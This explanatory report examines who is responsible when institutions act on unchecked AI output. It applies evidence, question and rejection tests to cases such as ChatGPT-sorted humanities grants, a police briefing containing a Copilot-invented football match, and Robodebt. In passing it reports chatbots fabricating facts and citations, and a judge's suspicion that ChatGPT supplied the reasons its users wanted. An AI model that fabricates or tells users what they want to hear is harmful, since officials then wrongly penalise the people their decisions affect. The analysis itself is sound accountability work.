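# Institutions that act on unexamined AI output: the harm done and who is responsible

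## The argument and the terms it needs

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide questions about individual people, such as whether a claimant owes money, whether a student cheated or which grants to end. Sometimes staff act on an AI output without checking it against evidence or reasons independent of that output, which this report calls unexamined reliance. When the output is wrong, this can cause institutional harm, meaning harm that an organisation does through its authority over people, by a penalty, a refusal, a ban, an accusation or a loss of funding. For instance, holders of American humanities grants lost their funding after officials used a chatbot to sort the grants.

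People who hear of such cases often respond that the AI wanted nothing and meant nothing, so the blame belongs to whoever acted on its output. Trent (2026), in *Don't Blame the Bot*, made this point about AI agents, programs that work through the steps of a task with little supervision, writing that an agent lacks "a badge, a conscience, equity in the company, or a court date". Luka Zurkic stated the philosophical half of the claim in *Meaning Without Experience* (Daily Philosophy, February 2026): "Artificial intelligence has no purposes of its own."

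Quiggin (2026) recalled in *We don't need to panic about AI* that "the computer made a mistake" was a routine excuse in the 1960s, but people stopped accepting it as they learned that the fault lay in bad input or badly written programs. Quiggin was responding to a security breach at Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, which the press had blamed on an AI agent. When telephone networks failed and Australians could not reach the emergency number, people blamed the telephone companies rather than the computers.

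The best-known ancestor of the argument is a maxim from IBM: "A computer can never be held accountable", and "therefore a computer must never make a management decision". Writers date it to 1979 but differ about where it appeared. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, places it on a presentation slide, while Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's website, cites a training manual. The only known evidence, according to Willison's *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), seems to be a photograph of a single page, which a Twitter user apparently first posted in February 2017 and attributed to internal IBM training. The page had turned up among a father's work papers, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the company's collection several times and found nothing, but this proves little because branch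 offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The photograph confirms the wording, but the year and the source rest on one person's word.

The maxim also differs from the argument that people now attach it to. It concludes that computers must be kept out of management decisions, whereas someone who blames the user of a chatbot has usually accepted that computers play some part in decisions and wants to know who is responsible for the result. The premises differ too, since the maxim's is about accountability and the modern argument is based on goals and conscience. An entity can be accountable without having a conscience of its own. A company, for example, arguably has no conscience apart from those of its staff, yet courts regularly hold companies to account.

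### The argument step by step

Written out, the everyday argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI has no goals or conscience beyond its user's.
2. Only a being with goals and a conscience of its own can be morally responsible.
3. People in the organisation chose to act on the output and could have examined it.

So responsibility for the result rests with people.

The claims about goals and conscience show only that the machine isn't responsible. They leave open whether anyone else is. Some philosophers think that a machine can cause harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility, a supposed *responsibility gap*. To rule this out, the argument needs the claim that people chose to act on the output and could have examined it. The argument also relies on a principle that speakers seldom state: someone who acts on a thing they could have checked is responsible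 for the harm that a check would have prevented. Most of us accept this about a pharmacist who fills a prescription without reading it. In AI cases, people mostly disagree about what counts as being able to check.

It follows that one can blame people without first settling what an AI is. Even if an AI had goals of its own, a manager who signed its draft of a dismissal letter unread would be no less to blame than one who signed a spiteful colleague's draft unread. The AI would also be at fault, and people might dispute how to divide the blame, but the manager would still be responsible.

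Even writers who agree that no present AI is a moral agent give different reasons. Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent* that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity (roughly, it regulates its own conduct and reflects on it), and that machines currently do none of this. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that AI systems "cannot choose not to act as they do". Sileno and Zurek (2023), in *Between Hammer and Terminator*, require control over one's actions, foresight of their outcomes, and the ability to judge both against some moral framework. They think engineers can reproduce all three to some extent, with moral judgement the hardest. On their account, a machine that applied a framework chosen by its designer would still fall short of full moral agency, because it had not chosen the framework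 itself. They also hold that humans remain ultimately responsible. But the second premise looks like a matter of degree on their test, and much closer to a yes-or-no question on the test of Porter and colleagues.

### People, or the user alone?

"Responsibility rests with people" does not specify which people. The modest conclusion is only that the machine is not responsible. The strong conclusion is that the user alone is responsible, not the company that made the tool.

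Quiggin defends the modest position. If an innocent request to a chatbot leads to a website breach, Quiggin argues, either the person who typed it or the corporation that produced the code made a mistake. If nobody can tell which, each should be liable for the full loss, and they should divide the bill between them.

Comparisons with hand tools support the strong conclusion, though less firmly than people suppose. In *Responsible AI* (2025), a piece for the Dutch university network 4TU.Ethics, Yuval Temam writes that the user is solely responsible for how a knife is used, provided that it was well designed for its purpose; otherwise the designer or manufacturer is responsible. That is a large proviso, and Temam also doubts that the rule applies to modern AI at all, because the systems are probabilistic and their workings are opaque. James Lewis, in *When you talk to your pet brick, does it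 talk back?*, an article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), also starts from the premise that AI is a tool, with instructions and no intent, but concludes that the humans who design and build it are responsible for its actions.

Part of the problem is the phrase "beyond its user's" in the first premise, which does not appear in Daily Philosophy's essay. In that essay, Zurkic traces an AI's purposes to the developers who choose its training data and what it optimises, the organisations that deploy it, and its users. If that is right, the maker has already given the tool purposes before anyone uses it. The strong conclusion then also requires the premise that the maker did its part properly, which does not follow from the machine's lack of conscience.

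### Three kinds of system

Whether a person could have examined an output depends partly on what produced it. Some systems run on fixed rules, which a programmer writes and the computer applies to everyone. Under one such rule, a claimant whose reported earnings exceed a certain figure might owe the difference. Trent writes that people gave older software in general both its goal and its method. A mistake in a rule affects everyone the rule covers, but anyone with access to the rule can read it and see what it does.

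In statistical scoring, developers collect many past cases with known outcomes, and a program fits a formula to them instead of following a hand-written rule. The formula turns the features of a new case into a number, such as the estimated chance of fraud or the chance that a machine wrote an essay. Porter and colleagues call machine-learning systems under-specified, because they reach a goal without explicit instructions on how to do so. The organisation decides how high a score must be before it acts. Even a well-calibrated score of 80 per cent only describes how similar cases tend to turn out, and one person's file may contain nothing that would confirm or refute the score. A reviewer has to go back to the evidence about that person.

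Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on enormous quantities of text to predict how a passage continues. They can produce plausible prose on almost any subject. Much of it is correct, but they can also produce made-up court cases, quotations or facts about people in the same tone as the rest. This is *fabricated output*, which many people call hallucination. Agents built on these models raise a further difficulty. As Trent points out, people usually give an agent the goal and leave the method to the software.

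Quiggin writes that nobody can inspect the hundreds of billions of parameters in a large model and work out why it did what it did. For many institutional decisions this is less of an excuse than it sounds, because a clerk can check whether a statement about an applicant is true by opening the applicant's file, without understanding the model.

### From output to decision

Suppose a student asks a college for a hardship grant of £800. A clerk pastes the application into a chatbot and asks whether the student qualifies. The chatbot produces a tidy paragraph that includes the claim that the student's parents own a second house, which the application doesn't mention. The clerk copies the paragraph into a memo and recommends refusal. The bursar, who has forty memos to get through that afternoon, signs it. The college refuses the grant, and the student misses a rent payment.

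The example is invented, but it follows a common route. Someone puts a question to the tool, the output goes into an internal document, an official uses the document to make a decision, and the decision affects a person. The internal document matters because once the paragraph is in a memo under the clerk's name, the bursar can't tell from the page which parts came from the application and which the model made up, and may take all of it for the clerk's own work. The output has no authority until an official adopts it, so the college has done nothing to the student until the bursar signs.

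The clerk in this story is the *operator*, the person who runs the tool and receives its output. The bursar is the *decision-maker*, who has the authority to adopt a policy or impose a penalty and may never have seen the tool. The college is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The company that produces the chatbot is the *maker*, called the developer or provider in some laws. One person can fill two of these roles. In a smaller college, the bursar might have typed the question too.

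This is a problem for the strong conclusion, because "the user" could mean the clerk, the bursar or the college. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Kate Crawford, who researches AI at the University of Southern California, called the current situation a type of shell game. If someone asks whether the designer, the deployer, the enterprise client or the end user is responsible, everyone can reply that they don't really know yet.

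### What "responsible" can mean

The people quoted so far do not all mean the same thing by responsibility. Quiggin is chiefly concerned with who pays, and Trent at least partly with who has to answer to a regulator, while the numbered argument is about who deserves blame. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish causal, moral and legal responsibility, as well as the tasks and duties that come with a role. The student's refusal letter can illustrate how the main senses differ.

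*Causal responsibility* means having been a cause of an outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the outcome. The false sentence, the clerk's memo, the bursar's signature and a college rule against helping families with two houses were together enough to produce the refusal, but the others would not have been enough without the false sentence. The chatbot was therefore a cause of the refusal, as were the clerk and the bursar. This does not yet establish whether any of them is to blame.

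*Moral responsibility* means being open to justified praise or blame. Porter and colleagues attribute an outcome to someone who caused it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe each other. A clerk who knew that chatbots fabricate, and who had the application open in another window, meets all of these conditions. The clerk is less clearly to blame if the college had said that the tool was reliable and allowed two minutes per file, and the managers who set those terms may then deserve some of the blame. The bursar's responsibility depends largely on whether forty memos in an afternoon was the bursar's own idea.

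*Accountability* is the obligation to explain a decision to others and to bear the consequences if the explanation fails. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, whereas Sileno and Zurek reserve accountability for whoever justifies the action, which is closer to the meaning here.) The bursar owes the student an explanation even though the clerk typed the question. "The system recommended it" is a poor explanation because it gives no reason related to the student's circumstances. A person can be accountable without being guilty. If the second house had come from a skilfully forged deed in the file, the bursar would still have had to explain the refusal, but the explanation would probably have succeeded. A chatbot can generate a justification on request, but it cannot be dismissed from a job if the justification turns out to be worthless.

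*Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo a sanction, and it can exist without moral blame. According to Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, it is almost undeniable that English private law does not require moral culpability for a duty to compensate. If the student sued for negligence, a court would ask whether the defendant owed the student a duty of care and breached it, whether the breach caused the loss, and whether the duty covered losses of that kind. The claim might fail on any of these points. If the clerk had committed a civil wrong in the course of the job, the college could be vicariously liable for it as the clerk's employer. *What's my role?* (2024) adds that vicarious responsibility does not depend on any causal contribution by the party who bears it. The college might then have to pay the £800 although nobody senior had done anything wrong, and the clerk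 might pay nothing despite deserving most of the blame.

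## What makes reliance on AI output unexamined

The everyday argument is that people are to blame because they could have examined the output, so it depends on what examining involves. Nearly everyone who handles an output reads it. Even the bursar with forty memos to sign presumably read some of each, but a person can read a fluent paragraph twice without learning whether it is true.

Three tests help to show whether a particular decision was a case of unexamined reliance.

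- **Evidence:** did anyone look at evidence independent of the output?
- **Question:** did anyone understand the question put to the tool?
- **Rejection:** could the people who looked at the output have rejected it?

Rereading the output to see whether it sounds right does not meet the evidence test, and neither does asking the same chatbot whether it is sure. In the college example, the clerk would have met the test by opening the student's application and finding that it listed no second house.

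The question test is needed because a true answer to a bad question can mislead. Suppose the clerk had asked the chatbot for any reason the student might not qualify. The chatbot could probably have found one for almost any applicant, but a bursar who saw only the reason would have taken it for a finding about this student in particular. Checking the facts in the paragraph wouldn't have revealed the problem.

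The rejection test matters because a careful reader makes no difference if the decision will go ahead whatever they find. Failing the evidence test is enough to make reliance unexamined. The other two tests cover cases where somebody checked the evidence but checking it could not have done much good.

Relying on a tool without checking each result is sometimes reasonable. A nurse who reads a temperature from a digital thermometer doesn't take it again with another instrument, because people have tested that kind of thermometer and know roughly how far out it can be. That evidence doesn't depend on the reading itself. An organisation could rely on an AI system in the same way if it had tested the system on the kinds of questions and cases it would handle, and knew how often it went wrong. A general reputation for cleverness isn't enough, since a chatbot's ability to write code is little evidence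 of how well it sorts a college's hardship applications.

A wrong decision does not prove that nobody examined the output. An official who checks the file and is deceived by a forged deed has made an honest error. A clerk who forwards a paragraph without checking it has relied on it unexamined, even if it happens to be correct.

Pretext is harder to distinguish from unexamined reliance. An official acting on pretext has already decided and uses the output to supply a reason. One test is whether the decision would have changed if the output had been the opposite. If not, the official cited the output without relying on it. The paperwork may look the same in both cases, but the difference matters for blame because an official who relied on the output carelessly was at least open to correction.

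### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 more than 1,400 scholars, writers and institutions lost grants worth over $100 million in total from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the American federal agency that funds work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Two groups sued, and McMahon, the federal judge who heard both cases, described how officials had chosen which grants to end in her May 2026 ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

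The NEH normally reviews grant applications carefully. Outside experts evaluate each application, staff make a recommendation, a council that includes 26 private citizens considers it, and the chairperson decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for roughly two decades, could remember only a couple of grant terminations, which involved grantees who had broken the terms of the award.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), a loose label for efforts to include groups that institutions have historically excluded. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the DEI connection of each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. They sent their ratings in a spreadsheet to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting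 unit within the President's office. Both were in their twenties, and neither had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects.

Fox went back over the grants that staff had marked "not applicable", looking for more to terminate. He gave ChatGPT the short project descriptions from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and then explaining briefly. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The spreadsheet of answers had more than 1,100 rows.

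Some of the answers are strange. ChatGPT answered yes for a grant supporting a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes, then restated the description and added "#DEI". It also said yes to a scholarly edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, because the edition would help people understand Roman history and law. It said yes to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, because the project celebrated Dutch colonial architecture.

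The prompt explains much of this, because "relate at all" is a standard that is very easy to meet and most work in the humanities concerns some group of people. But ChatGPT's answers did not follow that standard consistently. The answer was yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans and no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, with the explanation that the second "focuses on veterans".

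The grant applications explained what the projects were about, but when a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether he and Fox had reviewed them, he answered, "We did not." They hadn't looked at project websites either. They went by the description in the spreadsheet, the size of the grant and whether any money was left to recover. Fox then pasted ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a "DEI Rationale" column in the lists of grants to cancel.

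The lists went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project's funding when the rationale made clear that the project had no DEI component. But he added that, as Fox had made clear, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name on them and sent them from an address outside the agency.

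Everyone failed the question test. Because a term was undefined, nobody had a settled question to understand. That also rules out informed reliance, since nobody can measure how often a tool is wrong about a category with no fixed meaning. The other two tests gave mixed results. McDonald had compared some of the rationales with the descriptions beside them and seen that they didn't fit, but he had no power to stop the terminations. Fox and Cavanaugh had the power but did not check. An organisation could therefore truthfully report that one person had checked the output and another could have rejected it. But checking counts as examination only if the person who checks can either reject the output or get the person who can to take the objection seriously.

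### The ruling and its limits

McMahon ruled for the grantees on 7 May 2026. She held that the terminations breached the First Amendment's protection of free speech, because the government had punished viewpoints it disliked and grants it associated with the previous administration. She also held that they breached the guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and similar characteristics to choose which grants to end, and that Congress had given DOGE no authority to end NEH grants.

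The government's lawyers had argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument, comparing it to Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the results. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a case where Fox had read one of ChatGPT's rationales, disagreed with it and spared the grant. McMahon wrote that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument", and lawyers whom courts had punished for filing AI-invented citations could also have blamed the tool.

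This is about as direct an endorsement of the everyday argument as a court is likely to give, but its scope is narrower than it may seem. McMahon had to decide whether the classifications counted as the government's own for constitutional purposes. She did not have to divide moral blame among Fox, Cavanaugh and the people who sent them, and ChatGPT's maker was not a defendant.

McMahon based her ruling on the attempt to single out disfavoured ideas, whether or not the classifications were coherent, so the lack of examination did not make the terminations unlawful. The First Amendment problem would have remained even if Fox had read every application and labelled each one carefully. Carelessness was more relevant to the grantees' other claim, under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. McMahon left that claim undecided, partly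 because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear it. The ruling is therefore good authority that an institution is responsible for the output it adopts, but much weaker authority that it must check the output first.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination notices and barred it from enforcing them, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed on 6 July 2026. On 5 August McMahon told it to hold back 2.5 per cent of the funds in case the grantees' lawyers were later awarded a fee from the money; the lawyers had asked for 15 per cent. The appeal is before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of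 Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the court is still considering the equal protection question. The scholarly societies among the plaintiffs are pursuing a separate appeal, which one of them, ACLS, says concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

### Did anyone rely on ChatGPT?

There is a good case that ChatGPT had little effect on which grants were terminated. Before the first meeting at the NEH, Fox had started searching grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "indigenous" and "melting pot" and sorting the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of that meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" and commented that the roughly $322 million still unspent could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood that the aim was a clean slate. Fox testified that he wanted his second pass through the list to find more grants to terminate,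 so he was not looking for grants to keep.

Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. DOGE also ended several hundred grants that nobody had marked as DEI, so being cleared of DEI gave a grant little protection.

McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to cut, and supplied them. That is possible, but McMahon only suspected it and made no such finding. The phrase "relate at all" would by itself explain many of the answers.

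But McMahon found that officials had identified 1,057 grants as DEI and terminated them for that reason alone. Fox copied the rationales without changing them. Questioned under oath at his deposition, he defended several, including one for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction. He agreed that the film was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". This suggests that he would have reached some of the same answers unaided, but it doesn't show that he had thought about them at the time.

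Most plausibly, both things happened, one in the overall decision to cancel grants and the other in the reasons recorded for particular grants. DOGE had decided to cancel grants on a very large scale before Fox typed anything into ChatGPT, so for that decision the output was mostly for show. But nobody had a prior view about the Dutch house in Albany, and the reason given for cutting its funding came from ChatGPT output that nobody checked. If this is right, the people involved have less excuse than ordinary careless users, because they wanted the result in advance and can hardly complain that the chatbot misled them.

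Outsiders could not have learned any of this from the termination letters, which were form letters with no reference to ChatGPT or the individual project. When McMahon first blocked the terminations in July 2025, the court had no evidence that AI had played a part. The government initially produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned it. McMahon then ordered a fuller search, which yielded about 3,700 more documents, and the lawyers questioned Fox and Cavanaugh under oath. The use of ChatGPT emerged after these steps, a stage of litigation that few people who lose a grant or a benefit will reach.

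### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv with Maccabi supporters banned from the ground. The local Safety Advisory Group had advised the ban, relying on an intelligence briefing from West Midlands Police. The police's evidence included a fictitious earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham, which Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had generated.

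Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying Copilot was the source. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reported to the Home Secretary the same month that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support a ban it already favoured.

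The Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious complaints about police in England and Wales, has been working on the case since January. In a statement of 26 August, IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of the briefings. The senior officer, who led the work on the briefing, allegedly failed to ensure its accuracy. Guildford may have failed to ensure that such an influential document received proper scrutiny. The IOPC stressed that serving misconduct notices does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow.

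The evidence test is easy to apply here, because anyone could have checked the claim against a list of past fixtures in a minute. The rejection test is also easy to apply, since nothing suggests that anyone who handled the briefing lacked the power to cross out a sentence. The question test depends heavily on keeping track of where a statement came from. If Guildford's first account was honest, he did not know, as head of the force, that anyone had put a question to an AI tool, so he could not have asked whether the question was sensible.

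It is more doubtful that the invented match was decisive. The IOPC says that the briefing sent to the advisory group on 24 October underpinned the decision, but Aston Villa had announced the ban on 16 October. Unless the false match had also appeared in earlier papers, it can't have caused the original decision, though it may have helped the decision survive a review. The match was also only one item in a briefing that, according to the IOPC's account of the allegations, exaggerated the danger from the away fans compared with the danger to them, so the police would very likely still have recommended a ban without it.

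That makes the output convenient, but not quite a pretext, because a person with confirmation bias may sincerely believe the conclusion and think the evidence supports it. Their mistake is to examine evidence selectively. If Copilot had produced a report of Maccabi fans behaving impeccably in London, somebody might well have checked it. Confirmation bias also differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. Here the officers may have trusted the output because they liked the answer, so an organisation could correct its staff's excessive trust in computers and still have this problem.

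The advisory group's members took the match as evidence from the police and had no particular reason to suspect that a chatbot was its source. Readers can give weight to a false statement even when it was merely convenient for the people who put it in the document.

### When nobody knows whether AI was involved

Sometimes the only sign of AI use is the kind of mistake a document contains. In 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rewrote the terms of a grant programme for reducing teenage pregnancy to favour projects that concentrate on abstinence. Several counties and nonprofits sued, and Judge Christopher Cooper put the changes on hold while the case continues. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that Cooper looked at seven articles the department had cited. Two appeared to be invented and three did not exist in the journals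 named. He called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

Cooper inferred this from the errors, and the headline is more definite than the evidence justifies. Language models do cite plausible papers that don't exist, so the inference is fair for the two articles that appear to be invented. The wrong journals are weaker evidence, because careless people make that mistake too. Someone at the department may also have copied the references from another document without knowing that a chatbot had produced them, in which case the department would have relied on AI output even though nobody there had used AI.

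The criticism holds whoever or whatever produced the references, because it seems that either nobody opened the seven articles before the department put them in an official document, or someone did and published them anyway. If no AI was involved, the case falls outside the definition of unexamined reliance, but the officials failed in the same way. Cooper also addressed a point that McMahon left open. He found the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" and said that the government had not provided sufficient evidence for them. A failure to look at the evidence can thus help to make a decision unlawful in its own right, although this was a preliminary ruling and the government may yet win.

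Other government papers have had similar problems. According to Techdirt, the same department's May 2025 report on Americans' health, known as the MAHA report, cited studies that readers could not find and misdescribed others. Many people suspected that AI had been used. South Africa's draft national AI policy also contained fabricated citations, as did some reports that consultants supplied to governments.

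A fabricated citation is often a sign that the writer settled on the argument before looking for evidence. Someone writes that a programme works, or has a chatbot write it, and adds references to make the claim look respectable. Deleting the references would seldom change the policy. But judges, legislators and members of the public take them as a sign that somebody has read the research, so the people who might have checked are less likely to do so. The damage also depends on the stage a paper has reached. A draft policy can mislead those who comment on it, but nobody has yet been refused anything under it. The HHS citations, by contrast, appeared in the terms under which organisations had to apply for money.

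### A summary of twenty-eight interviews

Chatbots also summarise real material, and it is less obvious what checking a summary requires. The Welsh Government commissioned a review of Industry Wales, a state-owned body that ran forums for the aerospace, car and technology industries, and decided to close the body. The review drew on 28 interviews, for which officials used Copilot.

The details here come from The Daily Perspective's *Welsh Government Reveals AI Tool Decided Fate of State-Owned Body* (2026), which the outlet attributes to an "AI editorial persona". Anyone who wants to rely on the article's quotations should first compare them with the official record of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament.

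By this account, Keith Ridgway, who chaired Industry Wales, told the Senedd's public accounts committee that using Copilot to evaluate the interviews was "just wrong". He thought the review's evidence supported shrinking the organisation but not abolishing it, and that the interviews supported keeping a body specific to Wales. The government replied that Copilot had only transcribed the interviews and grouped the comments into common themes, and that officials had done the detailed analysis. The headline's claim that an AI tool "decided" the organisation's fate goes well beyond either account. There were other reasons to scrutinise Industry Wales, as the auditor general had found a breach of procurement rules and too little evidence for more than £1 million of assets.

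If the government's description is accurate, this may not have been unexamined reliance. That depends largely on whether the officials read the interviews or only the themes. Grouping comments into themes involves judgement about which remarks belong together and which are too minor to mention. Suppose nine interviewees said that Wales needed its own industry body, each for a different reason. A summary could put their comments under nine headings and make a widely shared view look like nine minor points. An official could detect this only by reading the interviews, which would take perhaps a few days, as there were 28.

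Copilot also produced the transcripts, so checking its themes against them would catch a misleading grouping but not a dropped sentence or a misheard "not". To catch those errors, someone would have to listen to the recordings, at least for the passages on which the recommendation depended, or send the findings back to people who could recognise a mistake. Ridgway told the committee that the reviewers should have brought the findings to Industry Wales's board for validation. The board had an obvious interest in the findings, but it could have pointed to missing comments, and the officials could then have checked its claims against the recordings.

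## How individuals are harmed when an institution trusts an output

The chairman of Industry Wales could tell a parliamentary committee that the government had misread the evidence. Few people who receive a debt notice or a fraud accusation can do anything similar, and an institution can harm them in ways that a private person making the same mistake could not.

If a neighbour believes a chatbot that wrongly says you owe him £500, you can tell him he is mistaken and refuse to pay. A tax office that makes the same mistake can take the money from your wages, and your employer will cooperate because the demand is official. The tax office can also repeat the mistake thousands of times. A faulty rule produces the same error in every file it covers, so the results look consistent and attract less attention than the varied, sometimes contradictory errors of a hundred careless clerks.

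The accused person then usually has to disprove the claim, as British sub-postmasters did when the Post Office treated shortfalls shown by its Horizon accounting software as money they had taken. This is hard without knowing the reasons for the claim, and officials may be unable to give any if they have only a score. An office that uses only paper records can also demand money that nobody owes it and refuse to explain, but software lets an institution make accusations with almost no effort, and answering one still takes the accused as much time and causes as much worry as before.

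### Robodebt

The largest of the well-documented cases, Australia's Robodebt scheme, used fixed rules, not machine learning, to find and collect supposed overpayments of benefits. The Department of Human Services ran it from about July 2015 to November 2019. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called it "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

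When approving compensation in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) described a simple procedure. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period to get an assumed fortnightly income, and compared this with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't explain owed a debt, which the department could recover from later benefits, a tax refund or a bank account.

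Averaging gives the right answer only if pay is steady. A hypothetical woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her $19,500 in earnings averages $750 over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $750 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits. Casual and seasonal workers are the most likely to have uneven earnings like these, and they are also more likely than most people to need benefits.

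According to Beach's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It carried on despite numerous tribunal decisions that rejected averaging as a basis for a debt.

Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says the letters did not explain how a debt had arisen and, for some periods, gave no telephone number. People had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand them itself. Some never saw the letters because they had moved house or no longer claimed benefits, and the department treated their silence much like an admission. The BBC's *Robodebt* reported that the Royal Commission found at least three known suicides resulting from the scheme and was "confident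 that these were not the only tragedies of the kind".

A settlement in 2021 gave claimants about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. These supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people had registered for it, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on their category, or ask for an individual assessment. Some who choose an assessment may wait until July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt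 contributed to the death of someone close to them.

In individual cases, Robodebt involved the same failure as unexamined reliance on AI, because nobody compared the averaged figure with the person's real fortnightly pay before demanding an explanation. The technology was no excuse, since anyone could have found the fault by hand from one casual worker's payslips. Higher up, the failure looks worse than carelessness. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials during the preparation of the Cabinet submission, and the other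 had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency automated accusations of fraud as well as debts. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it used a program called MiDAS, which also worked largely by fixed rules, to compare claimants' reports with employers' reports. If they disagreed, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire. A claimant who did not answer within ten days could be found to have committed fraud without any staff member having looked at the file. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped opening when they stopped claiming benefits. People found to have committed fraud could have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the state took wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

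Two records can differ because an employer typed the wrong date. A mismatch is a reason to think one of them is wrong, but it is very weak evidence that somebody lied, and the penalty was for lying.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. It concluded that 85 per cent of the roughly 40,000 that MiDAS had issued without staff involvement were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the roughly 22,600 others in which staff had played some part. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

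### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority had officials review the cases that its software selected, but gave them no access to the information behind the selection. In 2013 the authority, which also paid childcare benefits, adopted a statistical model that scored applications by the risk that they were inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model adjusted itself as it processed more cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Non-citizens received higher scores. A high score led to an immediate suspension of payments and a manual review.

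Officials asked parents for more evidence that they were entitled to the money, but parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid, which could easily be tens of thousands of euros. If a parent already labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, the authority's rule was to record deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking for either, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments.

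The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019, and social workers took more than 1,600 children from these families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It is hard to say how many of those children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt.

The model did not exist for the first nine of those years, so it cannot have caused the harm done then. Amnesty International itself describes the model as a small but important aspect of the affair. Much of the harm came from harsh rules, written by people, that turned a missing signature into a ruinous debt, and from the requirement that new anti-fraud methods pay for themselves out of the money they recovered. The model affected which files officials opened, and probably made the harm fall more heavily on foreigners.

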